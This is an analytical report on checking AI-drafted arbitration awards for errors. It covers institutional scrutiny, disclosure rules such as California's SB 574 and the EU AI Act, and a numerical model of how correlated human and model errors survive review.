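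The ICC Court approved 607 draft awards in 2025 (ICC, 2026), up from 577 in 2024 (HSF Kramer, 2025). It raised points on all but 12 of the 607. It also sent 67 drafts back for further work before it would approve them, about one for every nine approvals.

These numbers show that someone reads the drafts, but not how many serious errors the readers find. A missing date and an ignored claim each count as one point, and ICC does not publish how often its comments changed who won or how much they were awarded. The 67 returned drafts are a better sign of serious problems, though some may have needed only better explanations.

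### What scrutiny can and cannot catch

The people who review draft awards for the ICC did not attend the hearing and do not decide the case again. They can tell from the text that the reasons contradict each other, or that the figures in the orders differ from those in the analysis. If a fluent AI draft makes a mistake consistently, little in the text would alert them to it. The ICC's rules do not require its staff to look up the authorities an award cites, so five invented cases might or might not be caught.

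To find an omission, a reader needs something to compare the draft with. Until recently, ICC arbitrators had to draw up Terms of Reference at the start of each case, which summarised each side's claims and normally listed the issues. A reader could check the draft against this document. The rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 make it optional. Leaving it out saves time, but the reader loses a convenient way to spot the builder's missing defence.

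Alfakir (2026) reports in *The ICC Court's Scrutiny Function under Article 34* that the new rules also expressly extend the Court's mandate to the validity and enforceability of awards. Alfakir welcomes this as a way of protecting awards in advance. The change also directs those who review draft awards for the ICC towards defects that a losing party can still raise in court to have the award annulled, such as an issue left undecided. Scrutiny would be the last chance to correct a misread contract, but the ICC Court can still only comment on that kind of error.

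Even the ICC Court's scrutiny sometimes fails. In 2011 the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an ICC award that the ICC Court had approved. The tribunal had ordered an Indonesian gas company to pay about $17.3 million without examining whether it owed the money. Alfakir's study analyses legal rules and does not compare how often awards with and without scrutiny survive in court.

Parties who want a quick award object to the delay that scrutiny causes. ICC scrutinises drafts in expedited cases within two to three weeks, a noticeable part of a procedure meant to last six months. Scrutiny typically takes a week when a tribunal dismisses a weak claim early, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). An ordinary ICC case lasts 27 months on average, so even a month of scrutiny adds little, and arbitrators cause longer delays. In 2025 half of the final drafts in ordinary cases arrived late,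 38 of them by more than three months. ICC cut the arbitrators' fees in 47 of the cases with late drafts. Such cuts give arbitrators a reason to finish quickly, and therefore to let a model write the draft.

Under the ICC's new procedure for very fast cases, parties can also agree to an award without reasons, which leaves its readers with almost nothing to check. If the arbitrator relied on a faulty AI analysis, the award would not show it. Jones Day's *The 2026 Revisions to the ICC Arbitration Rules Enter Into Force* (2026) warns that omitting reasons may also make the award easier to challenge in some countries.

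Many institutions leave the text to the arbitrators. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre reviews drafts on much the same terms as the ICC, but the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration and its Hong Kong counterpart do not provide for such a review. London's maritime arbitrators mostly work without an institution. A reader who can only comment on a draft takes no authority from the arbitrators. Defenders of leaving the text to the arbitrators can fairly say that the parties chose them and never asked an institution's staff for an opinion, but this is a weaker argument against proofreading than against staff review of the decision.

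### Showing the parties a draft

The parties' lawyers know the file better than any institution does, and the side about to lose has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In the warehouse dispute with five errors, the owner would have seen at once that the draft never mentioned the fixed-price deal. Santé Québec and ARIHQ could have discovered within minutes that the five authorities the arbitrator cited did not exist.

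Some tribunals already show the parties a draft before the decision is final. World Trade Organization panels send governments an interim report with the panel's findings, and the governments can request a review of specific points. Under the free trade agreement that the United States signed with Central American countries and the Dominican Republic in 2004, an investor or a state can ask to see the arbitrators' proposed award on liability. Both sides then have 60 days to comment, and the arbitrators have another 45 to issue the award. English judges often send a confidential draft judgment to the lawyers, who can point out minor errors.

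The AAA does not show its drafts to the parties. Three lawyers in the collection by Er and colleagues accept this for simple documents-only cases, but think complex cases may call for disclosure of the draft, or at least of the AI's role and reasoning.

The usual objection to letting the parties comment on a draft award is that the loser will argue the whole case again, and this does happen. In *Egan v Motor Services (Bath)* (2007), the English Court of Appeal complained about lawyers who treat a draft judgment as an invitation to reopen the decision. An arbitrator can limit this by accepting only comments that cite a page of the draft and a page of the record, on matters such as a misquoted clause, an unanswered argument, or an error in an authority or a sum. Some arguments about the damages cap would still qualify, and they should, because a model can get a contract wrong by misquoting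 a clause or quoting only part of it.

Advance notice creates other problems. A party that knows it will lose can move its money or try to have the arbitrator removed. Confidential drafts also leak. In 2006, environmental groups published the World Trade Organization's interim report on genetically modified crops. An arbitrator worried about this can withhold the result and send the parties only the list of issues, the authorities and the calculations. That version would still have exposed the Québec citations and the missing fixed-price deal, but not how the arbitrator read the notice clause.

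The period for commenting on a draft award under the Central American treaty suits claims worth hundreds of millions, but a week would be enough for the warehouse dispute. If each side's lawyers spent five hours on the draft at £300 an hour, the check would cost £3,000, compared with an award of £85,000 when the right amount was perhaps nothing. The award would also be somewhat more final, because a party that saw an error in the draft and stayed silent could hardly ask a court to annul the award over it.

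### Software for citations and sums

Looking up citations is the easiest check to automate. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, has offered a free tool since 2024 that extracts the citations from a text and searches for them in its collection of US cases. It built the tool partly to catch citations invented by AI. Commercial legal database providers sell similar products, and some of these also compare quotations with the original.

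How well such a tool works depends on what it compares. Three of the five sources in the Québec award had case numbers that belonged to real but unrelated judgments. A program that checked only whether the number exists would have approved all three. It also has to match the number with the names of the parties. In the Indian insolvency case, some of the citations were real but the quoted paragraphs were not, so a tool has to search for quoted passages to catch that error. No such tool can detect when a real case, correctly quoted, doesn't support the arbitrator's point.

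The tool is also limited by the sources it covers. A collection of American judgments can't be used to check a Korean statute, an unpublished award or a journal article, all of which international arbitrators cite. The tool should then report that it could not find the source, and the arbitrator should look for it by hand. An arbitrator in a hurry may skip that search and treat a page of citations marked as verified as proof that the legal reasoning is sound.

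Arbitrators who hesitate to upload a confidential draft to an outside service can submit only the list of citations, which reveals little about the parties. The lookup is free or comes with a subscription that most arbitrators already have.

Spreadsheets have long done the same job for arithmetic. A spreadsheet would have caught the wrong total in the warehouse award, but not the concrete price taken from outside the record, because the multiplication using that price was correct.

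Software that does arithmetic can also be wrong. The British Ministry of Justice put a form online for divorcing couples to list their finances, and for long periods its calculator left debts out of a person's total. More than 3,600 files had wrong totals before an outside adviser noticed the error in 2015, although court staff, lawyers and judges had all had the chance to redo the addition.

Letting the parties check the calculation too is safer. In *RREEF v Spain*, a claim over cuts to renewable energy subsidies, the arbitrators decided in 2018 how to measure the loss and had both sides' experts calculate the amount before the final award. The parties could test every assumption behind the figure without seeing a draft of the award. This takes months in a large case, but in a small one the arbitrator can send both sides the spreadsheet and give them three days to check it.

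### A second arbitrator

A three-member panel gives the draft award two more readers who have seen the evidence and share the power to decide. Three-member ICC panels made 322 partial and final awards in 2025. Of these, 45 were by majority, so at least one arbitrator in each did not simply go along with the draft. Sole arbitrators made about 240 more partial and final awards that year.

Disagreement is an imperfect sign of careful reading. In 34 of the 45 cases, one of the parties had nominated the dissenter, and in the other 11 ICC could not identify the dissenter. Albert Jan van den Berg found in 2010 that dissenting arbitrators in investment cases almost always sided with the party that had appointed them. Such a dissenter looks only for errors that hurt that party.

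A full panel doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the draft either. The president usually writes it and the others comment. In the Singapore railway case, two other arbitrators sat with the president, and the award still contained about 60 authorities that neither party had cited. If two readers each miss 40% of errors independently, together they miss only 16%. But if the second assumes that the first has checked the contract, the pair may miss nearly as many errors as one reader would.

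Three arbitrators cost roughly three times as much as one, which is too much for small claims. The ICC normally appoints a sole arbitrator in expedited cases, and for contracts signed since June 2026 that procedure covers disputes up to $4 million unless the parties opt out. In 2025, 41% of new ICC cases were below that amount. A cheaper alternative to a full panel is to pay a colleague of the arbitrator for one day to read the draft award alongside the contract and the two closing briefs. The colleague should have no vote, and the parties would have to consent because the colleague would see confidential deliberations. Optional appeal panels provide a fuller review, but they start work only after the award.

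### Logs of AI use

A log records which AI tool an arbitrator used, when and for what, and perhaps the prompts and answers. It doesn't correct errors, but it can show that an arbitrator asked for a complete award before opening the exhibits. People may also be more careful if they know someone might read the log.

A few judges have published such records voluntarily. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as landscaping, and attached the exchange to his opinion. Readers could judge whether he had asked a leading question. Publishing an arbitrator's log would rarely be so harmless, because the prompts may contain trade secrets or the arbitrator's first impression of a witness.

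Secrecy is therefore the main objection. Losing parties would ask for the log in every case and search it for a clumsy prompt. An institution could keep the log sealed and release it only if a court finds specific signs of delegation, such as invented authorities. A list of tools, dates and tasks would reveal even less. The arbitrators in the Yukos case refused to provide a comparable breakdown of their assistant's work, and years of litigation followed.

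A sealed log would also protect honest arbitrators. In Québec, it could have shown whether Michel Jeanniot wrote the reasons first and asked for authorities afterwards, as he stated. In LaPaglia's case, it might have ended the dispute over whether the arbitrator used ChatGPT. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect courts to be more comfortable enforcing awards if the record of human oversight is clear. The most useful entry would be the arbitrator's own short answer to each issue, with a timestamp showing that it predates the AI draft.

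The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) platform probably holds much of this material already, since the AI's analyses, the arbitrator's comments and the drafts pass through it. But the parties have no clear right to see these records. Under the AAA's rules, they can buy copies of case documents unless the AAA considers them privileged or confidential, and they agree never to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses. A party that suspects the arbitrator approved the AI's draft without properly reviewing it would depend on the AAA, which sells the procedure, to release the evidence.

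Logs cost almost nothing to store, but they have gaps that more spending won't fix. They can record that an arbitrator had the damages clause open for ten minutes, but not whether anyone read it. They also cover only the tools connected to them, so an arbitrator who wants to hide the use of AI can open a chatbot on a private phone.

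## What do rules and laws require of arbitrators who use AI?

An arbitrator who signs an AI draft without reading it breaks nearly every set of guidelines on AI in arbitration. This usually has no consequences, because the guidelines are binding only if the parties adopt them. California has enacted a short binding law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union will apply a much longer one from 2 December 2027.

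The best-known guidelines come from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a Californian nonprofit; the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London; and the AAA. SVAMC circulated a draft of its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* in 2023 and issued the final edition in April 2024. CIArb and the AAA published theirs in 2025. The ICC and the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board (KCAB) issued new arbitration rules in 2026.

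| Text | May the arbitrator use AI? | Must the arbitrator disclose it? | Must the parties consent? | What follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC guidelines, 2024 | Yes, but not to decide | Only for AI information from outside the record | No | Nothing, unless the parties adopted them |
| CIArb guideline, 2025 | Yes, but not to decide | If AI may affect the evidence or outcome | No general rule; arbitrators should consult them | Nothing, unless the parties adopted it |
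| AAA guidance, 2025 | Yes, but not to decide | If AI materially affects the process or reasoning | No | No stated sanction |
| ICC rules, 2026 | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |
| KCAB rules, 2026 | No ban; early discussion encouraged | Through that discussion | No | No stated sanction |
| California's SB 574, from January 2027 | Yes, but for no part of the decision-making | Only for AI information from outside the record | No, and the text has no exception for consent | No stated penalty; courts may vacate on general grounds |
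| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, with extra duties for high-risk tools | To individuals, not companies | No | Fines; effect on the award unclear |
| India's draft regulations, 2026 | Courts only | Courts only | Courts only | Courts only |

### The same ban, with different duties to disclose

All three sets of guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision to AI, but they differ on which other tasks arbitrators may delegate. CIArb's are the strictest. According to Blakes' *From Algorithms to Awards* (2026), arbitrators following them should not delegate legal research or analysis, the interpretation of facts and law, or the application of the law. Read literally, this rules out asking a model for relevant precedents, which the SVAMC guidelines allow if the arbitrator first tells the parties.

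The SVAMC guidelines treat disclosure of AI use as generally unnecessary. But they require arbitrators to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, where practical, to let them comment. In the Québec case, that would have meant showing both sides the five invented authorities before the award. The duty would not help in the dispute over the late and defective building, because the damages cap that the model misread was in the record.

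The AAA's test for disclosure is whether AI materially affects the process or the arbitrator's reasoning. According to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* (2026), CIArb's guideline requires disclosure where AI may affect the evidence or the outcome. Both tests would cover the misread cap. However, the arbitrator judges whether the AI had an effect, and an arbitrator who read the draft before forming a view may honestly believe it had none.

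### Institutions leave AI mostly to the arbitrators

The ICC's new rules do not mention AI. The ICC took its list of case management techniques out of the rules so that staff can update it more easily (Salomon, 2026, *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability*). It could later add advice on AI to that list.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* (2026) argues that the ICC's arbitration rules already govern AI through their provisions on tribunal secretaries. Under Article 44, arbitrators may appoint a secretary after consulting the parties, but may not delegate decisions to the secretary. The ICC's guidance note lets secretaries research the law and draft the factual parts of an award, as long as the arbitrators review the work.

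Applying this to AI gives three levels of use. Arbitrators could use search, translation and transcription tools without disclosing it. They would have to disclose AI summaries, chronologies and legal memos, and check every output against its source. They could never let AI weigh the evidence or write the reasons, even if the parties agreed.

This scheme is workable, but it is one lawyer's interpretation. The ICC wrote Article 44 for people, who must sign a statement of independence before they start. An arbitrator who ignored the three levels would not clearly be breaking the ICC's rules.

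KCAB's rules go slightly further by encouraging participants to discuss AI early in the case. A note from the Vienna International Arbitral Centre keeps arbitrators fully responsible for AI-assisted work, according to Freshfields' *Principles guiding the use of AI in arbitral proceedings*. The SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm has had a guide to AI use since 2024, A&O Shearman notes. But as of February 2026, not all institutions had specific guidance, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026).

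### California's statute and India's draft

California's SB 574 prohibits arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also imposes a disclosure duty that matches SVAMC's almost word for word. The bill passed both houses with no votes against and became law on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) sets no start date, so the law takes effect on the state's default date of 1 January.

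"Any part" could cover a great deal. The statute does not settle whether it includes an AI summary of testimony, which some arbitrators regard as clerical help and others as part of deciding. The ban is also hard to reconcile with the AAA's AI Arbitrator, whose users agree to have the AI make a preliminary decision. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations* (2026) concluded from an early version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the system, and the final text keeps the ban. The AAA could reply that a human makes the actual decision, or that federal arbitration law, which overrides state rules hostile to arbitration agreements, protects the parties' choice.

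The statute's effect will depend on judges, who can vacate a California award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers or if misconduct substantially prejudiced a party. No court has tested LaPaglia's argument that an arbitrator who delegates to AI exceeds those powers. A consumer in LaPaglia's position could now cite the statute to support that argument, but would still need evidence that the arbitrator used AI.

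Legislators removed several duties as they revised the bill. The January version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. It also required them not to assume, as the Québec arbitrator did, that a source exists if the AI tool cannot cite one they can verify. A later version would have required judges to disclose their use of AI. Legislators removed that duty too, although lawyers must now tell the court when they use generative AI for a document they file.

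India's Supreme Court published a far more detailed text on 3 June 2026, but its 57 draft regulations apply only to courts. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and the human decision-maker alone is accountable. Two Indian lawyers, Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, warn against copying the draft into arbitration in *Beyond the Courtroom* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026). They argue that a court acts as a single institution, while counsel, arbitrators and arbitration institutions use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. The regulations were still a draft when Singh and Sharma wrote in September.

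### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act of 2024 permits "high-risk" AI systems but places its heaviest duties on them. Annex III, point 8(a) lists as high-risk AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law, and AI for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirms that this includes arbitration, because awards bind the parties. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines will not be binding. Lawyers expected the final version by the end of 2026.

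An AI tool counts as high-risk if it drafts reasons, or if it picks precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply. Tools that transcribe hearings, search exhibits or build chronologies are not high-risk, although a wrong date in a chronology can cause a party to lose its case.

The draft also exempts software that compares a judge's finished text with the file and lists factual points the judge has not addressed. An arbitrator in the warehouse dispute could have used such a tool to find the missing fixed-price deal. But the exemption is for tools that improve completed human work, so it may not apply when another AI wrote the text. It probably doesn't cover a tool that warns about a misread damages cap either, because detecting the misreading requires interpreting the contract.

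A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even with a human reviewer, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with that class. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers, who use the system professionally, must assign the oversight to competent people. Arbitrators are deployers, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), so a sole arbitrator would oversee their own use of AI.

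These articles require developers and deployers to make oversight possible, but set no standard for how many errors it must catch. In the experiment on patient messages, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts even though they were free to reject all of them.

Two other duties may be more useful to a losing party. High-risk systems must log their operation automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, which is longer than the usual deadline for challenging an award. But the Act gives the parties no general right to read the logs. Deployers must also tell individuals when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, which would benefit an employee but not a construction company. In consumer disputes, a 2025 EU directive adds a right to ask for human review of an automated outcome.

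All this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July postponed it (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The new date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their developers significantly change the design.

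The Commission's draft counts arbitral institutions among the bodies that resolve disputes, but institutions dispute who should carry the duties. In July, sixteen of them, including the ICC, CIArb and the AAA's international division, replied in the SCC Arbitration Institute's *Targeted consultation on the draft Commission Guidelines* (2026) that they only administer cases. They asked the Commission to limit the classification to AI used by or for the arbitrators in deciding cases. The blog post on the ICC rules warns that exempting institutions because of their status could free the AAA's AI Arbitrator from the rules. The institutions' proposed wording would probably still cover the AI Arbitrator, because it drafts awards for the arbitrator.

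It is also unclear which arbitrators the Act covers. It applies to deployers in the EU, and to deployers elsewhere if the AI's output "is used in the Union". The draft does not explain whether meeting that condition depends on the seat of the arbitration, where a party is based or where someone enforces the award.

A system is high-risk only if its developer intended it for a listed use, so an arbitrator who asks a general chatbot to draft an award may be using a tool that nobody has classified as high-risk. Under Article 25, a person who gives a general system a high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties, but it is doubtful that typing a prompt counts as doing so.

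### Should arbitrators have to disclose AI use?

The case for disclosing an arbitrator's use of AI starts from the parties' consent. Parties give up an appeal because they trust a particular person's judgment, so they have good reason to want to know if that person relied on a model. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that practitioners at a Singapore symposium in August called for more transparency from tribunals.

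Maurer (2026), in *AI = Arbitrators' Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that an award is at risk if the arbitrator used AI for decision-relevant tasks without every party's explicit consent. Maurer relies on the Québec judgment, but the judge did not require arbitrators to ask permission before using AI, so the judgment supports a narrower claim.

Supporters of disclosure also argue that AI use is hard to prove. Unless the arbitrator discloses it, a party has little evidence beyond invented cases and odd phrases. Early disclosure also lets the parties object while the arbitrator can still change course.

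Opponents answer that each new duty to disclose gives the losing side another possible breach to search for after the award. A&O Shearman already expects AI-related challenges to become a realistic means of delay. California's strict rules on arbitrators' conflicts of interest show how this can happen. In *Honeycutt v. JPMorgan Chase* (2018), an appeal court there vacated an award in an employee's favor because the arbitrator had not disclosed other cases involving the employee's lawyers. The bank did not have to prove that the arbitrator was biased.

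Disclosure may also penalise honest arbitrators. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not mention it.

Another objection is that arbitrators do not report their use of legal databases or spreadsheets, so they should not have to report their use of AI. This is convincing for search and transcription but less so for summaries and drafts, because the closest human equivalent is a tribunal secretary, whom ICC arbitrators may appoint only after consulting the parties. Treating AI like existing forms of help would therefore mean disclosing some uses and not others. These uses are hard to separate in practice, since one query to a modern research tool can both retrieve a case and write an analysis of it.

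If arbitrators need the parties' consent to use AI, a lawyer may not want to refuse a request from the person who is about to decide the client's case. An institution could avoid this by asking both sides before it appoints the arbitrator and telling the arbitrator only whether both agreed.

What arbitrators disclose also matters a great deal. If they sent the parties the AI's summary of their arguments to correct, as the AAA does, the parties would learn more than they would from a line in the first procedural order that the tribunal "may use AI tools". Such a line would soon become standard, and the parties would learn almost nothing from it. Correcting the summary would also make it harder for them to bring a tactical challenge later.

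### When a broken guideline could undo an award

Parties can give guidelines legal force by making them part of the agreed procedure, because departing from that procedure is a ground for challenge under both the New York Convention and the Model Law. If both sides agree that the SVAMC guidelines bind the arbitrator, an arbitrator who lets a model write the reasons for the award has departed from the agreed procedure.

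This could help with errors that courts otherwise leave alone, such as the misread damages cap. A judge can decide whether the arbitrator followed the agreed rule on AI without deciding what the cap means. If the judge annuls the award, the parties get a new decision, which may reach the same result.

The safest place for the parties to adopt the guidelines is a signed agreement or the arbitration clause itself. Blakes advises parties to settle their expectations in the terms of the arbitration or the first procedural order. But arbitrators can usually change their own procedural orders, so a court may not treat such an order as the parties' agreement unless it records that both sides consented. An order that the arbitrator will merely "take guidance from" a text creates few duties that anyone could breach, and so does wording that encourages arbitrators to consult the parties.

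General duties are an even weaker basis for annulling an award, because a court would probably want a more specific rule. Article 46 of the ICC rules requires arbitrators to make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable. The blog post on those rules infers that undisclosed and unchecked AI use breaches this duty, but concedes that a careful reader may call Article 46 boilerplate.

Even a clear breach may not be enough to annul an award, because courts usually also ask how serious it was or whether it affected the result. An arbitrator who used an AI transcription tool despite a total ban on AI would have broken the agreement, but few judges would annul an accurate award for that. US federal law has no separate ground for annulment when an arbitrator departs from the agreed procedure, so a party there would have to argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers.

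Under Article 4 of the Model Law, a party that knows about a breach and carries on without promptly objecting loses the right to complain. Disclosing an AI summary therefore gives the award some protection that hiding it would not. But a party must still seek annulment within three months of receiving the award, even if it learns about the AI only after that deadline.

Parties who want a binding rule without endless challenges could list the tasks that AI may not perform, require the arbitrator to disclose any other use of AI, and allow 14 days for objections. They would have to agree on this before either knows who will lose, because afterwards the loser will want to read the clause broadly and the winner will want to ignore it.

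## How much must be caught before the award?

Nearly every set of guidelines requires arbitrators to check what AI writes, but none specifies what share of errors they must catch. That share depends mostly on how often AI drafts are wrong, which nobody has measured, and very little on court review. If 5% of drafts would decide the case wrongly and the parties will tolerate wrong decisions in 1% of cases, checks before the award have to catch about four in five of these errors.

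### A model with four inputs

The calculation uses four numbers:

- *e* is the share of drafts that contain an outcome-changing error.
- *u* is the share of these errors that someone catches and corrects before the arbitrator issues the award.
- *c* is the chance that the losing party challenges a wrong award in court.
- *s* is the chance that the challenge corrects it.

After the checks, a share e(1 − u) of awards is still wrong, and the courts correct a fraction cs of those awards. The share left wrong is therefore e(1 − u)(1 − cs).

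The inputs are illustrative. Reed Smith's counts for London suggest about 3% for c and 38% for s, though publication bias probably makes the 38% too high. The 5% for e is a guess.

| Scenario, with e = 5% and s = 38% | Awards left wrong |
|---|---|
| No errors caught before the award, c = 3% | 4.94% |
| No errors caught, c = 30% | 4.43% |
| No errors caught, every wrong award challenged | 3.10% |
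| Half the errors caught, c = 3% | 2.47% |
| 80% of the errors caught, c = 3% | 0.99% |

In 1,000 awards, a tenfold rise in court challenges removes about five wrong ones, while a pre-award check that catches half the errors removes 25. The check covers every draft, but a court sees only the awards that someone challenges.

The required catch rate rises with e, the share of drafts that are wrong. To reduce errors to 1%, the checks have to catch half of them if 2% of drafts are wrong and 90% of them if 10% are wrong.

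The 1% target is arbitrary, and many parties would accept a higher error rate. They may only want an AI-drafted award to be as accurate as one their arbitrator would have written alone. If the arbitrator would have decided 3% of cases wrongly, checks on drafts with a 5% error rate need to catch 40% of the errors. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the arbitrator, the checks don't need to catch any.

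In that last case the reviewer can do more harm than good. The model above leaves out the correct drafts that a reviewer turns into wrong awards, but reviewers sometimes reject good AI advice, as the physicians in the diagnosis trial did. Suppose there are 19 correct drafts for every wrong one, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct drafts. About 1.9% of awards would then be wrong, almost twice the target.

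### Why the courts matter even less than this

For most errors about the merits, s is close to zero. The 38% comes largely from complaints about jurisdiction and procedure, and from appeals on English law that a judge had already found worth hearing. A court in a Model Law country will not correct a misread damages cap. In London, about a fifth of the parties who ask for permission to appeal on a point of law get it, and roughly half of those win. So s is around 10% for errors of English law if the parties have kept their right to appeal, and practically zero for wrong findings of fact.

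The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated case citation alone "would be enough" to overturn an award in the United States. Even a successful challenge doesn't guarantee a correct result, since the same arbitrator or a new one then has to decide the case again.

The other input, c, may be higher for wrong awards than for awards in general, because a party that should have won has more reason to sue. Suppose 50 of 1,000 awards are wrong and parties challenge 30. If they chose which awards to challenge at random, c would be 3%. If all 30 challenged awards were wrong, c would be 60%, and with s at 38% the courts would correct about 11 of them, leaving 3.9% of all awards wrong. For merits errors, the share left wrong is probably much closer to 5%, since lawyers advise clients not to sue when no legal ground fits.

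### Two checks can miss the same errors

Two checks might catch 80% of errors even if one can't. Suppose again that two readers, here the arbitrator and a colleague, each miss 40% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of errors get past both, and 0.8% of awards stay wrong. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reader adds nothing and 2% of awards stay wrong.

Real checks fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation between their misses measures the overlap, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. With these numbers, the share of errors that both checks miss is 16% plus the correlation times 24%. To bring wrong awards down to 1%, the correlation has to be below about 0.18.

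An arbitrator who reads an AI draft before forming a view is likely to overlook some of the same things the model did, and so is a colleague who reads only the draft. The losing side's lawyers know the file independently, so they should overlook fewer of those things, but they will look only for errors that hurt their client.

### How often language models err together

The cheapest second reader is another AI model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. An arbitrator who buys the two best products and uses one to check the other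 may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

The overlap was larger in a test of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without giving them access to legal sources. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

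Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k voters with average correlation φ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

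Adding models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes on similar tasks. Its panels improved when the researchers replaced some of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Asking the same model again helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

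If Kohli's correlation of 0.39 also applied to the two readers who each miss 40% of errors, together they would miss 25%, and 1.25% of awards would stay wrong. The correlation may not apply here, because people often disagreed about the items in Kohli's test, and errors overlap partly because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one picks. However, Kohli did adjust for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

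Models are less often wrong on the same question when they can work out the answer or look it up. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York judgments and asked whether each judgment supported a one-line description of it. A language model had written the descriptions in the style of lawyers' briefs. The best models were right 97% of the time. About 8.5% of the descriptions misled at least three models, but only 0.24% misled all seven. A second model should therefore be a good check on whether a cited case supports the point, if it is given the text of the case.

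The misread damages cap is harder to catch. Four of the six shared errors in *LLMs as a Jury* came from models following a common convention. In one, every model gave a quantity of energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Likewise, models that have seen thousands of contracts that cap total liability could all read an unusual cap on delay damages alone as also covering defects.

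Federico Ast, founder of the online dispute resolution company Kleros, proposes in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026) that tribunals run several independent models and require them to agree, much as a three-member panel guards against one arbitrator's bias. But research gives some reason to distrust such agreement. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

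Disagreement between models is more useful, because it shows a person which items to check. Someone who reviewed only the items on which Kohli's models disagreed would have seen about nine tenths of the panel's errors, but those items made up two thirds of the total. An arbitrator could do the same by having two models each answer the list of issues, then rereading the contract wherever their answers differ.

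### One fault in many confidential awards

If many arbitrators use the same tool, its errors recur across their awards. Suppose 200 awards depend on the same notice clause in a popular standard contract. Arbitrators working without the tool might misread the clause in ten of them, sometimes in favour of the builder and sometimes in favour of the owner. If they all relied on a tool that consistently misread it, all 200 awards would be wrong in favour of the same side.

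Economists and computer scientists call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared system can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan reply that the common objections fail or are not decisive. One clear advantage of a shared tool in arbitration is that its developer can correct a fault once for every future case, while nobody can correct a habit of thought in 200 arbitrators.

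But someone has to find the fault, and confidentiality makes that difficult. Each losing party sees one award and may take the result for an ordinary loss, unless it was a party to several of the cases, like the railway company in Singapore. With the model's original inputs, the courts would correct about two of the 200 awards, and other parties might learn of the fault from those judgments. If s is only 2%, the chance that the courts would correct any of the awards is about one in nine.

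By then most of the other losing parties would have missed the deadline for a challenge. The institution or company that runs the tool is best placed to find the pattern, because it can see many awards. It could rerun old cases after each correction and tell the parties whose result might change, but that would draw attention to its own mistakes.

### Appeals as a cheaper way to find errors

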